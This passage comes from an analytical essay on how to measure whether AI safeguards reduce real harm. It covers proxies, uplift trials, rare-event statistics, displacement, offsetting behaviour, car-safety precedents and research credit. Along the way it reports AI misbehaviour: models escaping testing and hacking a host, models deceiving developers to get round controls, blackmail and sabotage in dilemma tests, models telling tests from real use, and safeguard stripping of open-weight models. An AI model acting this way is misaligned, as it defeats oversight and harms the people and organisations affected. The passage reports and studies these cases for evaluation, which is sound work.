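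Some corrections are possible. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that uses Google search interest to separate changes in risk from changes in attention. The model also estimates how many recent events nobody has reported yet, because reports can arrive months late and make the latest period look too safe. Even without corrections, the databases give a minimum number of cases, since the true number can hardly be lower than the confirmed one.

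### Company reports

Developers publish how many accounts they have banned and how much content they have acted on. They can see conversations that journalists will never hear about, but they can report only the misuse they catch.

Suppose that 10,000 scammers use a chatbot and the company catches and bans 10% of them, or 1,000. The next year it installs a better detector, half the scammers leave, and it bans 40% of the remaining 5,000, or 2,000. The published number of bans has doubled even though misuse has halved. Trout and colleagues warn of this bias, and add that bans mix harm that happened with harm that the company prevented. A company could avoid the problem by having reviewers check a random sample of conversations every year under the same rules, and publishing the share that involved misuse. Reviewers would still miss scams that look like ordinary translation.

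### Police and hotline figures

Police figures measure harm more directly, because they are based on reported losses. But many victims never report the crime or never suspect that AI was involved, and a rise in the FBI's new count of AI-related complaints could mean only that more victims have learned to recognise a cloned voice.

Hotline figures often depend on how much companies detect and report. In the United States, AI developers send reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Trout and colleagues count these among the figures that reflect investment in detection, so a company that starts scanning more of its uploads will send more reports even if its users behave no worse. The total could also rise because abuse had become more common, and the total alone isn't enough to tell why it rose.

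### Surveys

Surveys reach people who never complained to anyone. Mengesha and colleagues recommend them for harms that are very common, such as sexual deepfakes, or too private for people to report. The surveys they cite mostly measure exposure. In one from October 2025, 35% of American adults under 50 said they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. That figure doesn't show whether the tools hurt or helped them.

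Surveys measure rare harms poorly. If one adult in 10,000 lost money to an AI-assisted scam last year, a survey of 2,000 adults would probably not include any victims. If 1% of respondents misremembered or ticked the wrong box, the survey would wrongly count 20 people as victims. Answers also depend on what people know, so a public campaign about voice cloning could raise the number who say it happened to them. Surveys also leave out people who died from the harm.

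### Reports that the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. This removes the need for a journalist to notice, but the definition is narrow. It covers:

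- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- unauthorised access to a model's parameters that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

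A chatbot that helped scammers take $5,000 each from 10,000 people would fall far below SB 53's threshold. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the law did not cover that either (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

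Outsiders will see little of what developers do report. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals. The state's first annual report of these totals is due on January 1, 2027. New York's RAISE Act takes effect that month. Mengesha and colleagues describe it as similarly narrow and say it does not require the reports to be made public.

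A new reporting duty increases the number of reports by itself, because nobody had to file them before. If California widened its definition, reports would rise again without AI becoming more dangerous. An obligation also doesn't guarantee complete records. Aviation has international rules for investigating accidents, but investigators had published a final report on only 57% of the 269 commercial air accidents between 2018 and 2023 that *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* mentions.

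### Proxy measures and how to check them

Because these counts are slow and incomplete, researchers mostly use proxies they can calculate in an afternoon. A refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. An attack success rate measures how often attempts to get past a safeguard succeed. A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of test questions.

All three can mislead. A model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate. An attack that works 1% of the time sounds harmless, but 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Scores on safety benchmarks often rise simply because models have become more capable, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that developers can present this as progress on safety. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, found that benchmarks often fail to predict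 how models behave in deployment.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 specialists in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Several of the technical researchers criticised their field's habit of reducing harm to one score, and one interviewee called a scale from 0 to 100 "totally arbitrary".

A developer can check a proxy by comparing the test with real misuse. The scam rings that OpenAI banned mostly asked for translation, so a refusal test made up of blunt requests to write a scam does not reflect most of what they asked for. A developer could instead replay messages from banned accounts and see how many the model now declines.

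Another way to test a proxy is to check whether it predicts something closer to harm across many models or tasks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests, as an example, that a safe stand-in task should explain at least a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks that researchers had not used to fit the prediction. That standard is low, since three-quarters of the variation could still come from something else, but few safety tests have had to meet any standard of this kind.

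The most demanding check is to improve the proxy deliberately and see whether anything else improves too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their test placed Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this 22% of the time.

Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Adding good ethical reasoning to the examples lowered it to 3%, and then using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations, even though the test results alone suggested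 that the problem was almost solved.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried examples in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. These were much less like the test, yet they produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the data, and this time the model also did better on an audit. So the same score on the dilemma test could reflect either a narrow change in behaviour or a broader one. Kutasov and colleagues call training on cases like the test risky because it leaves developers less able to detect remaining misbehaviour.

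The audit is also a proxy, run on Anthropic's models by Anthropic's staff, and it doesn't measure harm to real people either. But it is better evidence than the dilemma test, because nobody had trained the model on cases like those in the audit. Evaluators reading a safety score should therefore ask whether the developer trained on similar cases, and look for a second test that the developer didn't train for. Even that may not be enough, since Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

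### Measuring uplift

Uplift is a closer measure of harm than a refusal rate, because it concerns what a person manages to do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* defines it as people's performance with the AI system divided by their performance without it. An uplift of 1 means the AI adds nothing, and 5 means people do five times as well with it.

The experiment needs at least three conditions. In the control condition, people work without AI but with the search engines, manuals and software they would normally have. Taking these away would make the AI look more dangerous than it is. In the second, people use the AI as they would in real life. In the third, the AI works alone, which shows whether the people contributed anything or just passed on its answers.

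Suppose volunteers write 20 convincing scam messages an hour with ordinary tools, 30 with an unprotected chatbot (an uplift of 1.5), and 22 with a chatbot that has a safeguard (an uplift of 1.1). The safeguard has removed eight of the ten extra messages, or 80%, but it can't prevent the 20 that volunteers can write without a chatbot.

The task should resemble the real crime as closely as ethics allows. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they use a harmless task that needs similar skills, and then have to show that success at the harmless task predicts success at the real one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also recommends varying how much practice people have and which extra tools they get, because a determined criminal would have more of both than a volunteer.

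Small trials are dangerous here because they tend to find no significant difference, which can be mistaken for safety. Several published trials had 8 to 25 people per condition. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends choosing in advance the smallest uplift that would be worrying, then recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. To claim safety, a developer should show that the uplift is below a limit set beforehand, not just that the trial found no significant difference.

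The ratio can also hide the size of the problem. If AI raises people's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, the uplift is 5, and four more people in every thousand succeed. If it raises the chance from 40% to 60%, the uplift is only 1.5, but 200 more people in every thousand succeed. Uplift also doesn't measure how many people try or how much damage each of them does, so an evaluator who wants to estimate harm has to get those numbers elsewhere.

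### When the harm is rare

Suppose a model never attempts blackmail in 300 test runs. If its true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no attempts in *n* independent runs would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the rate. For 300 runs the bound is about 1%, meaning that a higher rate would have produced at least one attempt more than 95% of the time.

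For 300 runs, the bound is 1%. If the model then met a million similar situations in real use, the clean test result would be consistent with as many as 10,000 attempts. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean runs, all representative of real use. Running the same 30 scenarios 100,000 times each would not be enough, because the runs would be near-copies of one another.

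Small counts cause trouble after release too. Suppose that evaluators expect four serious incidents a year, and that two occur in the year after a new safeguard. Harm seems to have halved. If incidents happen independently at an average of four a year, the chance of two or fewer is:

*e*⁻⁴ × (1 + 4 + 4²/2) = 0.018 × 13 ≈ 24%

If evaluators expected four incidents in a year and saw two, the drop would not be convincing evidence that a safeguard worked, because two or fewer would occur in nearly one year in four without it. A single incident would not be convincing either, because one or none would occur 9% of the time. If evaluators had expected 40 incidents and seen 20, a drop that large would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 years.

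In practice the evidence is weaker than this, because the expected number is a guess. If "four a year" only means that four incidents happened last year, and two happened this year, then there were six in two years. Even if the rate hadn't changed, two or fewer of those six would fall in the second year 34% of the time. Incidents also cluster, because one faulty product can cause several at once, so years with unusually few or many incidents are more common than the formula assumes.

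A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. If each year is treated as an independent trial, four years without an AI catastrophe are compatible with a risk of up to 53% a year. (This is the exact figure, because 3/*n* is too rough for so few trials.) Showing that the risk was below 1% a year would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

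Evaluators can count near misses instead, such as models that get round their controls without hurting anyone. These are more frequent, so a real change would show up sooner, but evaluators would still have to argue that fewer near misses mean a lower risk of catastrophe. The data are currently poor. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected cases of AI systems apparently working against their users or developers from posts on X, but many people who see such behaviour never post about it. It concludes that nobody can estimate the true rate without the developers' internal monitoring data. SB 53 requires developers to report some deception by their models, but not a loss of control in which nobody is killed or injured.

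## Testing whether a safeguard reduced the harm

Even an accurate count of harm only covers what happened with the safeguard in place. To learn what the safeguard changed, evaluators need to estimate what would have happened without it, for example by looking at similar people, places or products that lack the safeguard.

### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, a company might switch on a new fraud filter for half of its accounts, chosen at random, and later compare how many people were defrauded using the accounts in each half. Because chance decides which accounts get the filter, the halves should be alike in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. The design assumes that a filter on one account doesn't affect fraud on another.

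A scammer with several accounts can violate that assumption. Suppose that each half would have produced 100 victims without the filter. The filter stops 40 frauds in its half, but the scammers carry out 30 of them from unfiltered accounts instead. The total falls by 5%, from 200 victims to 190, but the company counts 60 in the filtered half and 130 in the other, so the filter appears to cut fraud by 54%. Assigning the filter by country or payment card would reduce this problem, but would leave fewer units to compare.

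Measuring whether a safeguard reduced a rare harm takes a large trial. If one account in 10,000 leads to a police report each year and the filter halves that rate, the company needs about 470,000 accounts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A popular chatbot has enough users for this. Connecting the reports to the accounts is harder, because a victim doesn't know which account wrote the message. Police would have to match phone numbers or message texts from complaints against the company's records.

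Existing field studies are much smaller and measure earlier links in the results chain. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that warns people about risks while they use a chatbot, and measured changes in the awareness and behaviour of 45 users. If there were one serious incident per 10,000 users a year, researchers would have to follow 45 people for more than 200 years to expect a single case. Researchers can still experiment on people who behave badly. For *Taming toxic talk* (2026), Foote, Kumar and colleagues worked with seven large Reddit communities on a field experiment with 893 people, inviting users who had recently posted toxic comments to talk to a chatbot.

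No company should test its protection against biological weapons by removing it from half of its users, but it could run a trial of an extra safeguard whose value is uncertain while keeping the existing ones on for everyone. For outsiders to check the result, the company would have to publish its plan in advance, disclose the rule for assigning accounts, and report the harm linked to each group, including accounts it banned during the trial.

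### Staged release

A company can also switch a safeguard on in one place at a time. If Canada gets the filter in March and Australia gets it in June, the company can use the harm in Australia between those months to estimate what would have happened in Canada without the filter. Every user eventually gets the filter, so this is easier to defend than a trial that leaves half of them without it.

If a lottery decides the order, staged release is a kind of randomised trial. Otherwise, evaluators have to assume that the order is unrelated to how harm would have changed without the safeguard. That is doubtful if the company starts with the country that has just had its worst month, because harm there would probably have fallen anyway. Scammers can also appear to be in Australia by using a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. If the company releases the filter together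 with a new model, the comparison measures their combined effect.

Bengio and colleagues describe releasing models to progressively larger groups as a way to find faults early. With little extra work, evaluators could use the same schedule to compare harm between groups. The company would have to publish which groups received which version and when, why it chose that order, and weekly counts of harm in each group.

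### Before and after, with a comparison

When a safeguard starts for everyone on the same day, evaluators have to look outside the product for a comparison. For example, they could count fraud reports in the six months before and after product A introduces a filter, then compare the change with the change over the same period in product B, which has no filter.

| Product | Reports before | Reports after | Change |
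|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the filter | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| B, without it | 100 | 85 | −15 |

Reports about A fell by 40, but reports about B fell by 15 without any filter, perhaps because police had arrested some scammers who used both. If A would otherwise have followed the same path as B, it would have had 85 reports. The estimated effect is therefore 25 fewer reports, not 40. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

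Effect = (60 − 100) − (85 − 100) = −25

Evaluators can't directly check the assumption that the two products would have changed in parallel, but they can see whether the products moved together in earlier years. If the products differ in size, evaluators also have to decide whether "in parallel" means by the same number of reports or by the same percentage. Suppose reports about B had fallen from 200 to 170, a drop of 30 reports, or 15%. Subtracting 30 from A's drop leaves an effect of 10, while applying the 15% to A gives 25 again.

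If the reports are independent of one another, random variation alone gives the estimate of 25 a 95% range of about −11 to 61, which includes zero, so the filter may have had no effect. With ten times as many reports in every cell, the estimate would be 250, with a range of about 135 to 365.

The estimate also fails if scammers move from A to B. Suppose that, without the filter, police work would have cut reports to 75 for each product. The filter stops 15 of A's 75 frauds, but the scammers commit ten of those through B instead. The filter therefore prevents only five frauds overall. Evaluators would see the figures in the table, 60 reports about A and 85 about B, and would still calculate an effect of 25. Their calculation counts twice the ten frauds that moved to B, once as a fall in A's reports and again as a rise in B's, which they use to estimate how many reports A would have had without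 the filter.

B might instead copy A's filter. Reports about B would then fall because of the safeguard, and the estimate of its effect would be too low. If evaluators could find a third product that neither loses nor gains scammers, it would help with both problems.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tested the effect on productivity by comparing programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France, using public records from the code-hosting site GitHub. Among programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of releasing software fell by about half from a base of 2.4% over the first two working days, then recovered. The other three measures of output showed no significant change, so the evidence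 that the ban hurt productivity is weak.

Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians' use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose significantly after the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, points out that this weakens a difference-in-differences estimate, because some people in the blocked country still have access. Restricting the analysis to the first week, before many users had adapted, gave a fall in productivity of 8.7%. But a window this short doesn't measure a safeguard's lasting effect, which is usually what matters.

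For this design, companies would have to publish the dates of all changes to their models and safeguards and the number of people who used the product each month. They would also have to publish counts of harm, using the same definition throughout, starting at least a year before the new filter. News coverage of the filter could prompt more victims to report fraud involving A, so an audit of a random sample of conversations would be a useful second measure.

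### Comparing similar products

The weakest design compares products with different safeguards at one point in time, and assumes that the same sorts of people use them for the same things. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely than others to get cars with airbags and antilock brakes. Those cars would have fewer serious accidents even if the devices did nothing. This self-selection could be stronger with chatbots, because scammers have reason to choose the one that refuses least. A strict chatbot may therefore have few scammers among its users without having stopped anyone from running a scam.

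Researchers can remove this problem by sending the same simulated users to every product. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) did this with simulated users in a suicidal crisis, such as an elderly widow and a young man. It compared general chatbots with companion apps, which play a friend or another character. A conversation counted as highly harmful if it contained at least five warning signs. Depending on the simulated user and the app, 30% to 100% of companion conversations reached that threshold when the user was having suicidal thoughts, and 70% to 100% when the user was planning suicide.

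Each percentage is based on only ten conversations and describes what the app wrote rather than whether anyone was harmed. The products also differ in more than their safeguards. For example, a companion app told to play a bully may behave worse because of that role. To compare harm among real users, evaluators would need each company to publish its users' ages, countries and main uses, and to give researchers the exact version of the model those users had.

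### Displacement

All four designs can show that a safeguard reduced harm through one product while the same people did the same damage by other means. The basic correction is simple:

Harm avoided = harm blocked × (1 − share displaced)

If a filter blocks scams that would have taken $10 million, but the scammers still take 80% of that money some other way, the filter has prevented $2 million in losses.

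The best measurement of displacement among these studies comes from research on age checks for pornography sites. Twenty-five American states have passed laws since 2023 requiring adult websites to check visitors' ages, and some prominent sites responded by blocking everyone in those states. Brown, Davis and Pope, in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed individuals' browsing. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites, 50 were on sites that ignored the laws. Of the other 50 hours, people kept 30 by using VPNs, moved 10 to sites that had not complied, and gave up 10. The restrictions therefore displaced 80% of the hours they covered (40 of 50) and reduced the total by 50 × (1 − 0.8) = 10 hours.

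Aggregate data can show that users switched sites without showing how many did. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google search data to study the same laws. They compared each affected state with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states that stands in for the state without the law. An earlier version, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, reported that searches for the main site that complied fell by 51% within three months, while searches for one that did not comply rose by 48.1%. These percentages have different bases, so their similar size doesn't mean that the rise offset most of the fall. If the first site had started with ten times as many searches as the second, the rise would have offset less than a tenth of the fall.

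The formula assumes that displaced harm is as bad as the original, but it may be milder or worse. If 80% of blocked scammers continue with a worse tool and take three-quarters as much money, the filter avoids 40% of the losses (1 − 0.8 × 0.75), rather than the 20% the formula gives. The harm can be worse if, for example, scammers move from a company that would eventually have banned them to a tool that nobody monitors. Scammers who go back to writing scams by hand also count as displaced.

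Open-weight models are the hardest case because people can use them without oversight and the developer can't recall the copies, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), people have already retrained many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. A download count doesn't show who uses a model or for what, so if scammers stopped using a chatbot, evaluators might never learn whether they had quit scamming or switched to an open-weight model.

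Some people are more likely to make this move than others. Bengio and colleagues expect many users to lack the skill or incentive to strip a model's safeguards, and say that removing harmful versions from hosting sites significantly hinders casual users. The share who make the move may therefore be low among teenagers who want a fake nude of a classmate and high among organised fraud rings. A single average across such groups would mislead anyone deciding which of these safeguards to fund.

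How much a safeguard reduces harm also depends on how good the alternative models are. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). For a crime that needs the newest abilities, a closed model's safeguard may therefore delay skilled criminals by about half a year, which can help a lot if defenders use the time to fix their software. For a crime that needs only fluent translation, the safeguard causes no delay because open-weight models are already good enough.

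Displacement also makes each safeguard's effect depend on the others. Among ten chatbots, a filter that stops one from writing scams achieves almost nothing if the other nine will write them, but could achieve a great deal if the other nine already refuse. Each company could truthfully call its own filter useless because the others have none, even though filters on all ten would work. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem with open-weight releases, where each new model adds an acceptably small risk but the total becomes substantial. Evaluators should test what happens when a whole industry adopts a safeguard, as well as when one company does.

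### Harm that the safeguard causes

People may take more risks because a safeguard makes them feel protected, which economists call risk compensation or offsetting behaviour. Someone who believes a chatbot would refuse to give dangerous medical advice might stop checking its answers with a doctor. If a safeguard makes each risky act 20% less likely to end in injury, and people respond by taking 25% more of those risks, the number of injuries stays the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

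A safeguard can also refuse people who meant no harm. Imagine 1,000 requests from scammers and 3,000 from people asking whether a message is a scam, the same ratio that OpenAI officials gave for ChatGPT. A filter blocks 70% of the scammers' requests and 5% of the others. If 80% of the blocked scammers go elsewhere, the filter has stopped 140 scam requests and turned away 150 people who wanted to check a message. It may still be worth having, because one scammer can reach hundreds of targets and most of the 150 may have recognised the scam anyway. But if a company published only the number of blocked requests, its total of 850 would count as successes the 150 people wrongly refused and the 560 scam requests that were taken elsewhere.

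An American law required drug makers to get approval for their claims of effectiveness before they could sell a new drug, and patients died during the delay. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that this harm outweighed the law's benefit, according to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*. People harmed by a safeguard are easy to miss. An incident database may include a chatbot that helped a scammer, but it probably won't include one that refused to help a frightened user.

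One way to find these costs is to ask how a reply would affect the person who receives it. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) showed child safety experts messages from simulated young people in danger, each with two real chatbot replies, and asked whether each reply would leave the young person better off, worse off or much the same. A refusal can fail this test and still count as a success in a refusal rate. The experts' judgements are predictions, so a randomised trial should also record what happens to legitimate users.

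### How regulators counted the lives saved by safer cars

Regulators have faced most of these problems in estimating the effect of safer cars. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Kahane (2015) estimated that safety technologies in American cars, vans and light trucks saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012.

The agency began by measuring each technology separately. Since 1975 it has published 82 evaluations, usually comparing vehicles of the same model built just before and just after the manufacturer added a device. Kahane then applied the results to a national record of every fatal crash. For drivers in head-on crashes with other vehicles, the calculation works like this:

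| Technology added | Cut in remaining deaths | Deaths left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering column that absorbs energy | 12.1% | 879 |
| Lap-and-shoulder belt, worn | 42% | 510 |
| Frontal airbag | 25.3% | 381 |

The record contains only the 381 belted drivers who died in cars with all three devices, so Kahane used the measured percentages to estimate how many would have died without the devices. The estimate is 1,000, which means the devices saved 619 people. Kahane calls this "a leap of faith" because nobody can identify those 619.

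The method also separates the effect of vehicle technology from other causes. Deaths per mile travelled fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Kahane estimated that vehicle technology, including greater use of belts, had on its own reduced the risk to 44% of its starting level. All other causes, such as safer roads, better medicine and fewer young drivers, would then have reduced it to 43%, since 0.44 × 0.43 is about 0.19. He calculated the 43% by division, so any error in the 44% affects it too. With a simple before-and-after comparison, the whole 81% fall would have been attributed to vehicle technology.

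Dividing credit among the devices is less certain. Seat belts account for 329,715 of the lives saved and frontal airbags for 42,856, but Kahane notes that removing the devices from the calculation in a different order could change the split without changing the total. For 2012 alone, he credits belts with saving 15,485 lives, while the agency's official figure is 12,174. The official figure estimates how many more people would have died without belts in otherwise unchanged cars. Kahane's calculation removes the newer devices first, which leaves more deaths for the belts to prevent.

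The total also assumes that people would have driven as much, and in the same way, in more dangerous cars. Kahane accepts that rising deaths might have led to stricter licensing or lower speed limits, which would have saved some of the same people.

### Peltzman's objection

Peltzman argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that safety rules had made accidents less harmful and that drivers had responded by taking more risks. In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalled comparing actual deaths with an estimate of deaths without the 1966 rules. He found that accidents had become more frequent but less harmful, and that the number of drivers killed had not changed.

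Most later evidence supports a smaller offsetting effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the devices' direct benefits appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, had a better design because states had introduced seat belt laws at different times, much like a staged release. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison can make belts look useless or even harmful. Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by using only the changes in belt use caused by the laws. To test whether wearing a belt made drivers more careless, they also looked at deaths among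 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a driver's belt can't protect. Belt use had no significant effect on those deaths, and it clearly reduced deaths inside cars.

But they estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the regulator's estimate of 5,536. Belts make up more than half of Kahane's total, so if the regulator overestimated their effect in the same way there, that total is also too high.

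Winston and colleagues followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and found no significant effect of airbags or antilock brakes on accidents or injuries. They took this as a sign that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. But their sample included only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, far too few to detect the reduction in injuries of about 20% that engineers had expected from early airbags.

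Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work", though he still believes that every regulation causes some offsetting behaviour. He says his critics dispute only how much. The evidence on seat belts suggests that there was too little offsetting behaviour to cancel the benefit.

### What is missing for AI

The car estimates depend on a national record of every fatal crash, including what equipment each vehicle should have had. AI has no such record, and incident databases depend largely on what journalists notice. Regulators also know how many miles Americans drive, but people outside AI companies don't know how many chatbot conversations could lead to a particular harm.

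Car safety features are easier to evaluate than AI safeguards. Old and new cars share the road for years, so regulators can compare them under the same conditions, whereas a company can replace a chatbot for all its users overnight, which removes that comparison. Follow-up studies found that the effectiveness of belts, airbags and stability control stayed fairly constant, so old measurements were still useful, but an attacker can defeat an AI filter the week after somebody measures it. Reckless drivers also had little reason to seek out old cars without belts, while people who want to misuse AI may switch to a model without the safeguard.

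The last two differences matter much less when users aren't trying to defeat the safeguard, as with most people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis. A company could have clinicians rate a random sample of these conversations from just before and just after each update, without telling them which version produced the replies. That would resemble the regulators' comparison of cars built before and after a change, except that the clinicians would be counting bad replies rather than deaths.

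## Asking whether the safeguard would have existed without the research

Even if a perfect trial showed that a company's fraud filter saves victims $10 million a year, we would still not know whether the company would have had the filter just as early without safety research.

Courts' standard test of causation is the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm only if the victim would have escaped the harm without it. *Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this as by far the dominant test of factual cause in Anglo-American criminal law and in tort law, which covers compensation for injuries.

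### Where the but-for test fails

*Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses a well-known legal puzzle in which two people carelessly start separate fires. The fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Under the but-for test, neither person caused the loss, because the house would have burned down without their fire. Courts reject this conclusion and hold both people liable.

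Research can have the same structure. Suppose two university groups independently publish the method behind the $10 million filter. If either group had not published, the company would have used the other's paper. Neither paper made a difference on its own, so an evaluator who adds up their individual effects gets zero, even though the company took the method from research.

The opposite mistake is the double counting that Ton and colleagues warned about. If the filter needs a detection method from one group and training examples from the other, each group can truthfully claim a difference of $10 million, and their claims add up to $20 million.

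Some legal scholars prefer a looser test, under which an act need only be a contributory cause, meaning an essential part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Both fires pass because each was enough by itself. But Ferey and Dehez point out that this test shows little about how much each person contributed.

### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a rule for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. Each person's share is the amount they add when contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

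If either paper alone would have been enough, the group that arrives first adds the whole $10 million and the other adds nothing. If the filter needs both papers, the group that arrives second adds the whole $10 million. Each group comes first in half of the orders, so in both cases each gets $5 million on average.

| Case | But-for credit for each group | Total | Shapley credit for each group | Total |
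|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either paper is enough | $0 | $0 | $5 million | $10 million |
| The filter needs both | $10 million | $20 million | $5 million | $10 million |

The general formula is:

Share of *i* = sum, over every group *S* that includes *i*, of [(*s* − 1)! × (*n* − *s*)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)]

Here *n* is the number of contributors, *s* is the number in group *S*, and *v*(*S*) is what that group would have achieved without anyone else. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. With two contributors, the formula gives half of what *i* would have achieved alone plus half of what *i* adds to what the other would have achieved alone.

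Contributors don't always get equal shares. Ferey and Dehez give the example of three firms that poison a fish pond, where the largest polluter needed one of the other two to reach the lethal dose. The largest polluter's share is two-thirds, and the others get one-sixth each. The shares are the same if a filter needs a company's engineers and a paper from either of two research groups. Under the but-for test, the company would get all the credit.

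The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a benefit that has all four of these properties. The shares add up to the total, people who contribute equally get equal shares, anyone who never adds anything gets nothing, and dividing two benefits separately gives each person the same total as dividing them together.

### Why it is a poor guide to the next grant

In *Shapley values* (2019), Nuño Sempere argues that donors should try to maximise their Shapley value instead of their but-for effect. In his strongest example, 20 people can either work together on a project that needs all of them and is worth 100 units, or each run a separate project worth 10. Under the but-for test, each person on the joint project gets credit for all 100 units, so all 20 join it and produce 100 in total. Each person's Shapley value on the joint project is only 5, so people trying to maximise that would run the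 separate projects and produce 200.

But as the table above shows, a group gets $5 million under the rule whether its paper was redundant or indispensable. A funder deciding whether to renew a grant needs to know which it was.

The shares also depend on how we count the contributors. If we count the company in the three-way example as three engineering teams, all of them essential, each research group's share falls from one-sixth to one-twentieth, even though neither the filter nor the research has changed. Sempere found the same effect in an invented case of a charity that reminds parents to vaccinate their children. Treating the government as ten agencies instead of one raised the charity's cost per vaccination from $0.40 to $2.20.

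People can earn credit for work they never did. In another of his examples, three qualified people apply for a job that will produce 100 units of benefit. The organisation gets credit for 75 units and each applicant gets credit for 8.33, including the two who aren't hired.

A more serious problem is that the rule can pay for too many attempts. Commenters on the forum post *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* worked through a case with three teams, each of which has an independent 50% chance of solving a problem. In dollars, say a solution is worth $8 million, however many teams find it, and each attempt costs $2 million:

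| Teams that try | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| 2 | 75% | $6 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| 3 | 87.5% | $7 million | $6 million | $1 million |

If all three try, each team's share of the expected benefit is about $2.3 million, which is more than its costs, so all three go ahead and the net benefit is only $1 million. Simple but-for reasoning can lead to an even worse result. A team that assumes the other two will try calculates that it makes a difference only if it succeeds and they both fail. The chance of that is 12.5%, which gives an expected benefit of $1 million, so the team stays out. If all three teams reason this way, nobody tries. They would do best to agree that one or two of them will go ahead.

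The post defends using Shapley values when the other parties are still deciding what to do. Once their decisions are final, a funder should estimate what one more grant would add. Shapley values are more useful for dividing credit afterward, and even then an evaluator should report the but-for effect alongside them.

The puzzle of the two papers mostly goes away when an evaluator judges safety research as a whole. The evaluator can treat both groups as one contributor and ask whether the company would still have had its filter without either group's work. The others who might have produced the filter are people outside the field, especially engineers working on the company's own products.

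### Would somebody else have done it?

Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus at roughly the same time, so mathematics would still have had it if either man had never lived. Sociologists of science call such cases multiple discovery. Research is replaceable to the extent that somebody else would have produced the same result.

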